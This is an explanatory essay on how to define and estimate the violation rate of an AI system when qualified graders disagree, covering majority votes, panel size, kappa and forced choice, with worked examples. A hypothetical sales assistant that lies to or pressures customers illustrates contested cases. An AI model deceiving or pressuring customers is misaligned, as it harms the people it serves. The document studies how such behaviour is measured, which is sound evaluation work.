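# Defining the true violation rate when human graders disagree about individual cases

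## Why must a violation rate be defined before it is estimated?

A violation rate is the share of an AI system's interactions that break a norm, such as a norm against deceiving users. Developers use violation rates when deciding whether to release a model, and outside auditors use them to compare systems. In most audits, the auditor draws a sample of transcripts, each the record of one interaction. Graders, who are people qualified to apply the norm, judge which transcripts violate it. The auditor then reports the share of violations with a confidence interval, a range that accounts for chance in which transcripts were sampled. In large audits, a language model, called a model grader, often replaces the human graders.

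In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe an audit of this kind at OpenAI. They took the opening turns of real ChatGPT conversations, had a candidate model write the next reply, and used a model grader to count misbehaviour in 20 categories. They report the rates per 100,000 turns because the rates are so small. They note that every rate refers to the output of a fixed grading procedure, which they have validated but which may be imperfect.

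An estimate's error can only be judged against a defined quantity. If careful graders would all agree about every transcript, that quantity is simply the share of transcripts that are violations. But if they would disagree about some transcripts, "the true violation rate" has several possible meanings, and for a rare violation the rates under those meanings can differ tenfold on the same transcripts.

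### The quantity behind the estimate

Statisticians call the quantity a study sets out to estimate its estimand. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) distinguishes this from the estimate, the number a particular study produces. The estimate differs from the true value because of sampling. A confidence interval describes the likely size of that difference, but it does not show whether the analyst chose the right quantity to estimate.

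Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, illustrate this with a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients would not make the comparison valid, because the two numbers estimate different things. They find the same fault in published comparisons of attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make an AI system misbehave succeed. Their own framework relies on an "oracle" that determines whether each response is a violation. Where a company policy applies, the oracle can be an expert's ruling, which is reasonable as long as the experts would agree.

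Researchers also have to choose the estimand early. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks them to fix it before they collect data, because otherwise they can switch to a different quantity after seeing the results. For example, an auditor with five verdicts on each transcript could count a transcript as a violation if one grader says so, or three, or all five, and settle on a rule after seeing which figure looks best. This can happen without bad faith. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term "target substitution" for quietly replacing a hard question with one that is easier to compute, and an auditor could do this by using a majority vote because it is very easy to compute.

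Recent audits show that the choice of grader and standard can change a rate substantially. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) audited language models for deception in conversation. Three model graders read the same 120 transcripts and gave compliance rates of 80%, 82% and 95%. The graders that gave 80% and 82% still disagreed about 26 of the 120 transcripts. The choice of grader also changed which model ranked higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 64% when GPT-5.5 was the grader, but they scored 80% and 97% when Opus 4.7 was the grader.

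*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked AI-written clinical notes and varied only the instruction to the reviewing model. The model confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a confirmed failure. Both studies used models as reviewers, so they are weak evidence about how much qualified people differ, but good evidence that a rate is hard to interpret without a stated standard.

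### Norms taught by example

When graders disagree about a case, an auditor might hope to find out which side is wrong by checking what the norm requires. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) can take roughly this approach in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, because they estimate what share of Pinterest views goes to content that breaks a written policy. Their model grader's false positives are mostly borderline content, but they still count them as measurement error because the metric is supposed to follow the policy's text.

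Some norms have no such text. An organisation can instead show graders transcripts already marked as violations or as acceptable, and ask them to judge new ones in the same way. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) develops a method of this kind, in which past decisions guide both people and language models in applying a community's norms.

Suppose graders learn a norm against manipulating customers from the cases. In every case marked as a violation, the assistant told the customer something false and pressed for a quick purchase, and in every case marked as acceptable, it did neither. In a new transcript, the assistant presses hard but says only true things. A grader who learned "do not press customers" calls this a violation, while a grader who learned "do not lie to close a sale" accepts it. Both rules fit every marked case, and the graders have no other text that could show either of them to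 be mistaken.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the difficulty of learning a rule from an example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A father bares his head on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out whether it matters which hand he uses, or whether he may put the hat back on once inside. He must ask himself, "What precisely is it about his conduct that is to be my guide?" Courts that follow precedent have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* lists, as one of the main philosophical questions in the area, how to decide when two cases are the same and when they are similar. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies the point to AI. Several rules may fit the past cases equally well, and a judge then chooses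 among them on grounds such as justice or policy, which the cases do not supply.

Writing the rule down would reduce the number of disputed transcripts but not eliminate them. Hart's example is a ban on vehicles in a park, which plainly covers cars but may or may not cover roller skates. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the same observation about people who label data for training AI, noting that principles such as "avoid harm" do not settle in advance how to weigh them against each other in a borderline case.

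An authority could also rule on the disputed transcript. On Hart's account, such a ruling is partly a choice, which makes the norm more definite. Graders can apply the ruling in the next audit, but it is much less clear that it shows what the norm already required when the system produced the transcript.

### Flags, slips and contested transcripts

A flag is one grader's verdict that a transcript is a violation. A transcript's flag probability, *p*, is the chance that a grader drawn at random from the qualified pool flags it. If 300 graders in a pool of 1,000 would flag a transcript, its *p* is 0.30.

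Some of those 300 graders might have misread the case. A slip like this is a verdict that the grader would withdraw on a careful second reading. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true once and false another time. Tiredness or distraction explains the change, and nobody would defend the answer "false".

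Other disagreements remain however careful the graders are. A transcript is contested when careful, qualified graders disagree about it. The sales transcript above is contested, because each grader could reread it many times and still stand by their own verdict.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, build this distinction into a statistical model. They separate the answers a rater would consistently endorse when working carefully from the answers the rater actually gives, and they allow an item to have more than one correct rating. Raters would still disagree about such an item even if none of them made mistakes. To reach a yes or no, the model compares the share of raters who choose an answer with a cutoff. This cutoff, which they call a policy determination, cannot be derived from data about the graders.

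### One population, five rates

Two imaginary systems, A and B, show what is at stake. Their transcripts come in three kinds.

| Kind of transcript | Flag probability *p* | Share of System A | Share of System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violation | 0.95 | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| Contested | 0.30 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Clean | 0.001 | 98.9% | 99.55% |

A grader misses one clear violation in twenty and flags a clean transcript by mistake once in a thousand readings. Each transcript has a probability *p* that a grader will call it a violation. Graders' verdicts are independent given *p*, so once *p* is known, one grader's verdict doesn't help predict another's.

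On average, 10 of every 10,000 transcripts from System A are clear violations and 100 are contested. An auditor could report any of the following as System A's violation rate.

| What the auditor counts, System A | Rate | Per 10,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that any of three graders flags | 1.05% | 105 |
| Expected-grader rate: the average of *p* over all transcripts | 0.49% | 49 |
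| Majority rate, panel of three | 0.32% | 32 |
| Majority rate, panel of five | 0.26% | 26 |
| Threshold share: transcripts with *p* above one half | 0.10% | 10 |

Every row uses the same transcripts and the same pool of graders. The figures, which later sections derive, are exact values for the whole population, so none of the differences between them come from sampling error.

Larger samples will not remove the differences between the rows either. Suppose two teams each draw 100,000 transcripts from System A. One team assigns each transcript a single grader, newly drawn from the pool, and the other uses the majority verdict of three graders. Their 95% intervals will be about 0.45% to 0.54% and 0.28% to 0.35%, respectively. These intervals do not overlap, even though neither team has made a mistake.

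Published studies differ in whose verdicts they use as the reference, usually without comment. Dobi and colleagues validate their model grader against a majority vote of three people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with AI can disempower users, validates its classifier against one human labeller's ratings, which it treats as ground truth. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents keep within the limits of a task, uses a model grader that flags too many violations and adjusts the resulting rate towards what it calls the true violation rate. Such an adjustment moves the estimate towards the rate that the reference verdicts define, and when people disagree about some of the transcripts, one labeller and a panel of three define different rates.

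### Why rarity matters

The rates in the table range from 0.10% to 1.05%, a spread of a little under one percentage point. For a system that violates a norm in 40% of its transcripts, a one-point difference is minor because it changes the rate by only one fortieth. Fogliato and colleagues saw a larger difference when they reran an audit with every setting fixed and got compliance rates from 82% to 87%. But for a system with a violation rate of 0.5%, an increase of one point triples the rate.

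Contested transcripts make up 1.0% of System A's output, so the way an auditor counts them can move the violation rate by up to one percentage point. That would matter little if 40% of the output were clear violations, but only 0.1% is. Contested transcripts therefore outnumber clear violations ten to one, and the rate depends mostly on how the auditor counts them. If a developer will release a system only when its violation rate is below 0.3%, System A fails with a panel of three graders and passes with a panel of five, even though the system has not changed.

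Grading mistakes also distort the measured rate more when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Leaving aside the contested transcripts, System A has nearly the same proportions. Its 10,000 transcripts contain ten clear violations, and a single reading of the clean ones produces about ten mistaken flags.

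Estimating a low rate also requires a large sample. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 200 transcripts for estimating how common a violation is, which gives a margin of error under five percentage points either way when the rate is 10% or less. That is enough for its purpose, but at a rate of 0.5%, a sample of 200 contains one violation on average. OpenAI used a much larger sample, grading new replies to roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Even a sample that large has a 95% chance of containing at least one instance of a behaviour only if the behaviour's rate is about 0.003% or higher. With samples of this size, sampling error becomes smaller than the uncertainty from the choice of estimand.

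Which system ranks as worse depends on the same choice. System B produces two and a half times as many clear violations as System A, but a fifth as many contested transcripts. An auditor who counts only transcripts with *p* above one half will rank B as worse, at 0.25% against 0.10%, while one who gives enough weight to the contested transcripts will rank A as worse.

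## How often do qualified graders split, and why?

In the example, the 1.0% share of contested transcripts in System A's output is an assumption, and most of System A's violation rate depends on it. Studies in which several people judged the same items leave little doubt that qualified people often disagree about hard cases. They are weaker evidence of how common hard cases are in a system's ordinary output, because the researchers mostly used collections that contain many of them.

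### Clinicians, pathologists and other graders

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses in difficult conversations about psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, or emotional reliance on AI. They agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases.

In the same announcement, OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company warns that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can significantly change the reported numbers.

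The clinicians' disagreement does not show how uncertain those two percentages are, because the clinicians judged ChatGPT's replies in especially challenging conversations, while the percentages are estimates about users in ordinary traffic. To learn how much the 0.07% depends on who is judging, OpenAI would have to ask several clinicians whether the same users show signs of psychosis or mania, and it does not report doing so.

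An agreement rate also does not show how the disagreement is spread. Suppose two clinicians agree about a response 75% of the time. Clinicians might split evenly on half of the responses and all agree on the rest, or about 15% of them might dissent on every response. Both patterns produce roughly the same agreement rate, but in the first, half of the responses are contested, while in the second, the dissent might consist entirely of slips.

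In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025) asked eight pathologists to diagnose 792 suspected melanomas from German hospitals. The pathologists, who had a median of 34 years' experience, worked independently and chose between invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma, an ordinary mole and a group of other diagnoses. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions. On 9.1%, no more than four pathologists agreed on a diagnosis, and the most experienced member of the panel decided.

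The splits were concentrated in early disease. The panel was unanimous on only 10 of the 73 lesions it classified as non-invasive melanoma. It reached no majority on 34 of 103 invasive melanomas up to one millimetre thick, compared with 3 of 96 thicker ones.

Crowdworkers also disagree often. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) analysed HateXplain, a public dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in the training portion. Crowdworkers are not experts, so this is weaker evidence about qualified graders, but it shows how much the amount of disagreement depends on where a norm's line falls. In the test portion, 405 of the 950 disputed posts had only "hate speech" and "offensive" labels. If the workers had been asked only whether each post was normal, they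 would have been unanimous about all 405.

Crowdworkers and pathologists were each unanimous on roughly half of their items, but these rates aren't directly comparable because a panel of eight has many more chances to split than a panel of three. Three graders have a 37% chance of being unanimous about a contested transcript with *p* = 0.30, but eight graders have only a 6% chance. Eight graders would even split on about a third of clear violations, because each grader has a 5% chance of missing one. The share of items with any dissent therefore grows with panel size and can be lower or higher than the contested share. In System A, where 1.0% of transcripts are contested, a panel of three would show dissent on about 0.94% of transcripts and a panel of eight on about 1.8%.

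Researchers often don't report how often graders split on individual items. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, studied three benchmarks that test how well language models judge software-engineering work. Researchers usually replace the human ratings of each item with their median, then report one agreement score for the whole benchmark. In one benchmark, six people rated each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes describing a change to their code) from 0 to 4. When rating how well the messages described the change, all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of them, and the highest and lowest ratings were at least two points apart on nearly half. The median hides this disagreement because a message that everyone rates 2 can have the same median as one with ratings from 0 to 4.

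The share of strongly disputed items also varied between tasks. In a benchmark of code summaries, all three raters gave different scores on only 3% to 12% of items, depending on the programming language and which aspect of quality they were rating. An auditor therefore cannot take this share from another study, even one in the same field.

He and colleagues also point out that if researchers select items because a panel split on them, that panel's agreement on those items will be low by construction, partly because of chance. On disputed code summaries, GPT-4-turbo appeared to judge better than people did, but a human rater put in the model's place appeared to have the same advantage. An auditor can avoid this problem by using one set of graders to find disputed transcripts and a different set to measure how much people disagree about them.

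### Agreement when violations are rare

When violations are rare, a high agreement rate is weak evidence that graders agree about violations. Suppose two graders from the pool read the same 10,000 transcripts from System A. On average, their verdicts are as follows, rounded to whole transcripts.

| | Grader 2 flags | Grader 2 accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 flags | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Grader 1 accepts | 31 | 9,919 | 9,951 |

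The graders agree on 99.4% of the transcripts, but Grader 2 confirms only 18 of Grader 1's 49 flags, or 37%. Almost all of their agreement is on transcripts that neither flags.

Both figures follow from the flag probabilities. Two independent graders both flag a transcript with probability *p*², and exactly one of them flags it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Writing E[ ] for an average over all of System A's transcripts, E[*p*] is 0.004939, which is the expected-grader rate, and E[*p*²] is 0.001803. This gives:

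- Agreement = 1 − 2(E[*p*] − E[*p*²]) = 99.4%
- Share of flags confirmed = E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = 37%

Researchers often use a statistic called kappa to correct for agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If two graders each flagged 0.49% of System A's transcripts at random, they would agree on about 99.0% of them. The real graders agreed on 99.4%, which is only slightly higher, so kappa is about 0.36.

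For graders from the same pool, kappa also equals the variance of *p* divided by E[*p*](1 − E[*p*]). When violations are rare, this is very close to the share of flags that a second grader confirms. Both measures are much more informative than raw agreement. System B has fewer contested transcripts than System A, but its graders agree on 99.7% of transcripts, hardly more than System A's. A second grader, however, confirms 61% of System B's flags, and its kappa is 0.61.

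Kappa also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on the mix of items as well as on the graders. Suppose the auditor builds a sample with equal numbers of clear, contested and clean transcripts. The same graders, applying the same norm, would agree on only 83% of this sample, but their kappa would rise to 0.65. An auditor who tests graders on a sample enriched with violations therefore cannot assume that the agreement rate or kappa would be the same for ordinary traffic.

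Verbal labels for kappa add little. Haggenmüller's team obtained an overall kappa of 0.701, which counts as "substantial" on a popular scale, but the statisticians Landis and Koch based that scale's cutoffs on personal opinion. The overall figure also hides the panel's lowest agreement, a kappa of 0.428 for non-invasive melanoma.

In System A, Grader 1 flags 31 transcripts that Grader 2 does not. About 21 of these are contested, and nearly all of the other 10 are clean transcripts that Grader 1 flagged by mistake. The table of verdicts would look the same whatever the proportions were, so an auditor needs other evidence to tell contested cases from mistakes.

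### Slips and different readings

The cause of a split matters because more careful work removes slips but not different readings of the norm.

The melanoma study shows signs of both causes. In 11 cases, all eight panel members agreed on a diagnosis that differed from the hospital pathologist's, so some of the original diagnoses were probably slips. Working methods may also matter. One hospital requires a second pathologist to check every melanoma diagnosis and routinely runs extra laboratory tests on suspicious lesions. The panel disagreed with 5.7% of its diagnoses, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. The hospitals may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of these methods.

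One pathologist on the panel diagnosed non-invasive melanoma in 4.7% of the 792 lesions and another in 18.6%. All eight panel members are very experienced and looked at the same images, and random mistakes would largely cancel out over so many lesions. They more likely draw the line between non-invasive melanoma and neighbouring categories in different places.

The most experienced pathologist, who decided the cases without a majority, diagnosed non-invasive melanoma least often and invasive melanoma most often. Of the 72 lesions this pathologist decided, 37 were labeled invasive melanoma, nearly a fifth of all the invasive melanomas in the final dataset. A different arbiter could easily have produced a different rate.

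Muhumuza and colleagues looked for slips more directly, using the words that HateXplain crowdworkers had highlighted to justify their labels. If the workers who disagreed had misread the posts, they should often have highlighted different words. But when one worker chose "hate speech" and another "offensive", their highlights usually overlapped. In 58.2% of these pairs, the words both workers highlighted made up more than half of all the words either highlighted, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. Many of these workers seem to have noticed the same evidence and differed over how bad it was.

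This makes inattention a less likely explanation but does not rule out slips, since a worker can highlight the right words and still choose a label they would withdraw on reflection. The researchers acknowledge that, with only three labels per post, a single misreading could produce a two-to-one split.

### What forced choice hides

A grader can also find both verdicts reasonable. Most audits require a yes or a no, so this grader has to pick one, and their verdict looks the same as one from a grader who had no doubts.

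Guerdan and colleagues include this possibility in their statistical model. They call the set of answers that a grader considers reasonable the grader's response set. For a question about whether a transcript is a violation, there are three possible response sets: "violation" only, "acceptable" only, and both. For each transcript, the model has three components:

- **θ\***, the shares of graders who hold each response set when they work carefully.
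- **E**, the error matrix, which gives the probability that a grader who holds one response set reports another by mistake.
- **F**, the forced-choice matrix, which gives the probability that a grader with a given response set picks each verdict.

The shares of graders who give each verdict are **O** = **F**(**E**θ\*). The flag probability *p* is the share who answer "violation". In the worked example, the matrix **E** represents slips. If all careful graders would regard a clear violation as "violation" only, **E** gives each of them a 5% chance of reporting "acceptable" only.

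Barring slips, a grader who considers only one verdict reasonable always picks it. A grader who considers both reasonable picks "violation" with some probability, *f*. A transcript's flag probability, *p*, is the share of graders who consider only "violation" reasonable, plus *f* times the share who consider both verdicts reasonable. Very different groups of graders can therefore give a contested transcript the same *p* of 0.30.

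| Group of graders | "Violation" only | "Acceptable" only | Both reasonable | *f* | Flag probability *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 30% | 70% | 0% | n/a | 0.30 |
| Mixed | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Undecided | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.3 | 0.30 |

Graders may split because they disagree about the norm, as in the settled group, or because they all think the transcript could go either way, as in the undecided group. An auditor who collects one yes-or-no verdict from each grader cannot distinguish these groups, however many graders take part.

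Guerdan's team prove a general version of this result. Even if graders make no mistakes, their forced choices determine the distribution of response sets only when the task is fully specified, meaning that every possible response set has its own answer option. The proof compares the number of equations with the number of unknowns: with two answers and three response sets, the matrix **F** has two rows and three columns, so infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same verdicts. The remedy is to add a third answer, "maybe", for graders to use whenever they find both verdicts reasonable.

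The missing information can greatly change a violation rate. Suppose an auditor uses a kind of threshold share, counting a transcript as a violation when at least half of the graders consider that verdict reasonable. With the same yes-or-no verdicts, System A's rate would be 0.1% if the graders were settled, because the contested transcripts would not count, and 1.1% if the graders were mixed or undecided, because those transcripts would count.

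In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the published version of this work, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested how far forced choice can mislead someone choosing a model grader. They used nine commercial language models and 11 existing rating tasks, on properties such as toxicity and factual consistency. When they picked the model whose forced choices agreed best with people's, as is common, it performed up to 31% worse on practical tasks, such as estimating how often a property occurs, than the model they picked using response sets.

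The human side of the experiment is partly a simulation. The existing datasets contained only people's forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a person who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable. They repeated the analysis for a range of values. For the language models, they could estimate this probability by asking for both a forced choice and all the answers the model considered reasonable. In a preprint of the study, the estimates for whether a summary was fluent ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 depending on the model. The models differ widely in how they choose when unsure. It is reasonable to suspect that people do too, but the experiment did not measure this.

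Forced choice understates prevalence in this simulation. If 30% of graders flag a transcript, and 30% of those who accept it would also have considered "violation" a reasonable label, then 51% consider that label reasonable (0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70). The transcript would therefore exceed a cutoff of one half on response sets, despite falling well short of it on forced choices.

The direction of this error depends on the definition of a violation. Apart from slips, every grader who flags a transcript considers "violation" a reasonable verdict, and some who accept the transcript may too, so flags can only undercount the graders who hold that view. But forced choice would overstate the number if an auditor wanted to count only graders who consider "violation" the sole reasonable verdict. In the mixed group, 30% of graders flag the transcript, 50% consider "violation" reasonable, and 10% consider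 it the only reasonable verdict.

In their model, the researchers also assume that all graders resolve doubt in the same way. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail. In practice, one grader might flag every doubtful case while another accepts them all.

### One true verdict or several

Even if an auditor could remove every slip and record every doubt, some graders would still give different verdicts. Chew and colleagues describe two ways to interpret this. The first assumes that each item has a single true label, which all graders are trying to report, so a grader who consistently gives a different label is consistently wrong. The second allows each grader to have their own true label for the item, so two graders can disagree without either being wrong.

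They illustrate the first interpretation with the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. An annotator with medical expertise marks it as true both times, and one without that expertise marks it as false both times. The claim is true, so the second annotator is wrong despite answering consistently. A norm that graders learned from examples, such as the norm against manipulating customers, may have no comparable fact to check.

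How we interpret disagreement between graders affects what a violation rate can mean. If each transcript has one true label, as latent-class models assume, graders' verdicts are imperfect evidence of it, and statistical methods can try to correct their errors. If the true label can differ from grader to grader, there may be no errors to correct, and the rate has to summarise a range of legitimate verdicts.

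Chew and colleagues propose a statistical test of which interpretation better fits a set of labels. They applied their framework to a dataset in which several annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found that item difficulty, annotators' general tendencies, passing circumstances and the match between annotator and item all contributed to the variation. Such an analysis can show whether graders differ in a structured way, but not whether the norm permits those differences, because graders could share a misunderstanding or differ in ways the norm's owner would reject.

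Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out a related circularity in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*. Researchers often take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate and how much is error. To avoid this circularity, an auditor needs evidence other than the disagreement itself.

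### What regrading can show

One way to investigate why graders split is to give them the same transcripts again without showing them their earlier verdicts. If a grader's verdict changes, the cause must be a slip, an unresolved doubt or a change of mind, because the norm and the transcript are the same as before. If two graders repeat their verdicts and still disagree, the split probably reflects a lasting difference between them.

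Having graders judge the same transcript again can separate the groups in the table above, which single verdicts could not. For a contested transcript, two different graders agree 58% of the time in all three groups. But a grader would repeat their own verdict every time in the settled group, 80% of the time in the mixed group, and only 58% of the time in the undecided group. These figures leave out slips and assume that doubtful graders decide afresh on each reading.

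Regrading also helps with rare violations, because the auditor can start with the flags. Suppose Grader 1 rereads the 49 transcripts they flagged in System A, with the same care as before. They would uphold about 39 of the flags if graders are settled about contested transcripts, 29 if they are mixed and 18 if they are undecided. Grader 2 would uphold 18 under all three assumptions. The gap between how often graders uphold their own flags and each other's therefore indicates how much of the dispute comes from settled differences in reading. Rereading the flags cannot find violations that Grader 1 missed, so the auditor would also need a sample of the transcripts that Grader 1 accepted.

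Model graders are easy to test this way because an auditor can run them as often as needed. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how consistent such graders are with themselves across several tasks and found enough inconsistency to make this testing necessary.

Results from human graders can mislead in a few ways. Graders may remember a transcript and repeat their verdict to be consistent. A grader who always accepts transcripts when in doubt will appear settled, even though they find both verdicts reasonable. Asking them whether the other verdict would also be reasonable would reveal this. A grader can also make the same mistake every time, as in the vitamin D example.

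Asking graders for their reasons can expose some of these steady mistakes. Gruber and colleagues describe a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) in which annotators explained their labels and the explanations were then judged for validity in a second round. In an audit, a grader who flagged a transcript because they thought the assistant had lied about a price would probably withdraw the flag on learning that the price was correct. If the grader had instead flagged it because the assistant pressured the customer, the correct price would be no reason to withdraw the flag, and other graders might accept the explanation as valid but still reach the opposite verdict.

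## What does a majority vote measure?

Auditors who collect several verdicts on each transcript usually combine them by majority vote. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers label text, describes voting as easy to implement and often hard to beat. Medical researchers similarly use expert panels when no single test can settle a diagnosis.

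The share of transcripts that a panel flags depends on the system, the graders, and the size of the panel. The auditor chooses that size, often based on cost.

### From flag probability to majority rate

A panel of three flags a transcript if all three graders flag it or if exactly two do. Since verdicts are independent given the flag probability *p*, all three graders flag it with probability *p*³. Exactly two flag it with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because any of the three could be the one who accepts it. The panel therefore flags the transcript with probability

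*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For System A, this gives:

| Kind of transcript | Flag probability *p* | Chance that a panel of three flags it | Number per 10,000 | Flagged per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear violation | 0.95 | 0.993 | 10 | 9.9 |
| Contested | 0.30 | 0.216 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Clean | 0.001 | 0.000003 | 9,890 | 0.03 |

The total is 31.6 per 10,000, or 0.32%. About two thirds of these transcripts are contested.

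A panel of five flags a transcript when at least three graders do, which happens with probability 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. For a contested transcript this probability is 0.163, and System A's rate falls to 0.26%. As the panel grows, the fraction of its members who flag a transcript approaches *p*. An unlimited panel would flag every transcript with *p* above one half and none with *p* below it. It would therefore flag only the clear violations, and the rate would be 0.10%, the same as the threshold share with a cutoff of one half.

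| Panel size | Chance of flagging a contested transcript | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.49% | 0.40% |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.32% | 0.29% |
| 5 | 0.163 | 0.26% | 0.28% |
| 7 | 0.126 | 0.23% | 0.28% |
| 15 | 0.050 | 0.15% | 0.26% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.10% | 0.25% |

The majority rate is therefore a different quantity for each panel size. The rates in the table are increasingly accurate estimates of 0.10% only if the auditor has already defined a violation as a transcript that most of the pool would flag.

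Panel sizes vary in practice. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) reviewed 318 medical studies. Two or fewer experts judged each patient in 29% of the studies, three or four in 55%, and five or more in 16%. In 21% of the studies, the reviewers could not tell how the panel had reached its decisions.

Panels with an even number of members also need a rule for ties. With a panel of four, System A's rate is 0.18% if ties count as acceptable and 0.45% if they count as violations. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, advise researchers to consider an odd number of members when a panel votes. Only 29 of the 81 studies they reviewed reported anything about how the panel handled disagreements. One of these used four experts and treated the condition as absent whenever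 they disagreed.

Some studies use two graders and call in a third only when they split. If the third grader is also drawn at random from the pool, this is equivalent to a panel of three. The first two graders both flag with probability *p*². They split with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the third then flags with probability *p*, so the total probability of a majority flag is again 3*p*² − 2*p*³. In System A, the third grader would read only about 63 of every 10,000 transcripts. The two procedures are not equivalent if the same senior colleague breaks every tie.

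### When most graders would flag the contested cases

Larger panels lower System A's rate because its contested transcripts have a *p* below one half. If 60% of graders would flag each of them instead, a panel of three would flag a contested transcript with probability 0.648, and a panel of five with probability 0.683. System A's majority rate would then be 0.75% with three graders, 0.78% with five and 1.10% with an unlimited panel, which would count every contested transcript as a violation.

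The expected-grader rate would be 0.79%. Panels of three and five give slightly lower rates because voting also removes nearly all mistaken flags on clean transcripts. With larger panels, the growing count of contested transcripts outweighs this effect.

A very large panel's rate is also extremely sensitive to small shifts in opinion near one half. If 49% of graders would flag each contested transcript, an unlimited panel would report 0.10%, and if 51% would, it would report 1.10%. A panel of three would report 0.58% in the first case and 0.61% in the second. A slight change in who qualifies as a grader could therefore multiply the large panel's rate by eleven while hardly affecting the small panel's.

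### How panel size can reverse a ranking

With three graders, System A looks worse than System B, at 0.32% against 0.29%. With five, System B looks worse, at 0.28% against 0.26%.

Per 10,000 transcripts, System A has 15 fewer clear violations than System B but 80 more contested transcripts. System A therefore gets the higher measured violation rate if the panel flags more than about 19% (15/80) of contested transcripts. A panel of three flags 21.6% of them, which gives System A the higher rate, while a panel of five flags 16.3%, which gives System B the higher rate.

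*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives a constructed example of a related reversal involving classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Every item in the example has a true label. Scoring two classifiers against a single rater's labels ranks them in the correct order, but scoring them against the majority vote of three raters ranks them in the wrong order.

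Rankings can also change in practice when the labels keep more information than a majority vote. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes a 2023 contest to detect sexism in tweets, for which six people labelled each tweet. The organisers scored systems against both the majority label and the full distribution of labels. The team that came first on the majority label came 14th to 16th on the full distribution. The two scores also reward different kinds of output, so majority voting may not account for the whole change.

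### Looser and stricter rules

An auditor could count a transcript as a violation if any grader flags it, or only if all of them do. If each of *n* graders independently flags the transcript with probability *p*, the chance that it counts as a violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ under the first rule and *p*ⁿ under the second. The auditor could also discard every transcript on which the graders split and report the violation rate among the rest.

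| Rule | A, three graders | A, five graders | B, three graders | B, five graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any grader flags | 1.05% | 1.43% | 0.68% | 0.91% |
| Majority flags | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.29% | 0.28% |
| All graders flag | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.19% |
| Split cases dropped | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

The any-grader rule suits tasks in which people often overlook something but rarely imagine it. *What is the ground truth?* (2021) studied audio tagging, in which annotators list the sounds they hear in a recording. A model that accounted for the annotators' estimated competence accepted more labels than majority voting, which suggests that a minority was sometimes reliable enough to justify a label.

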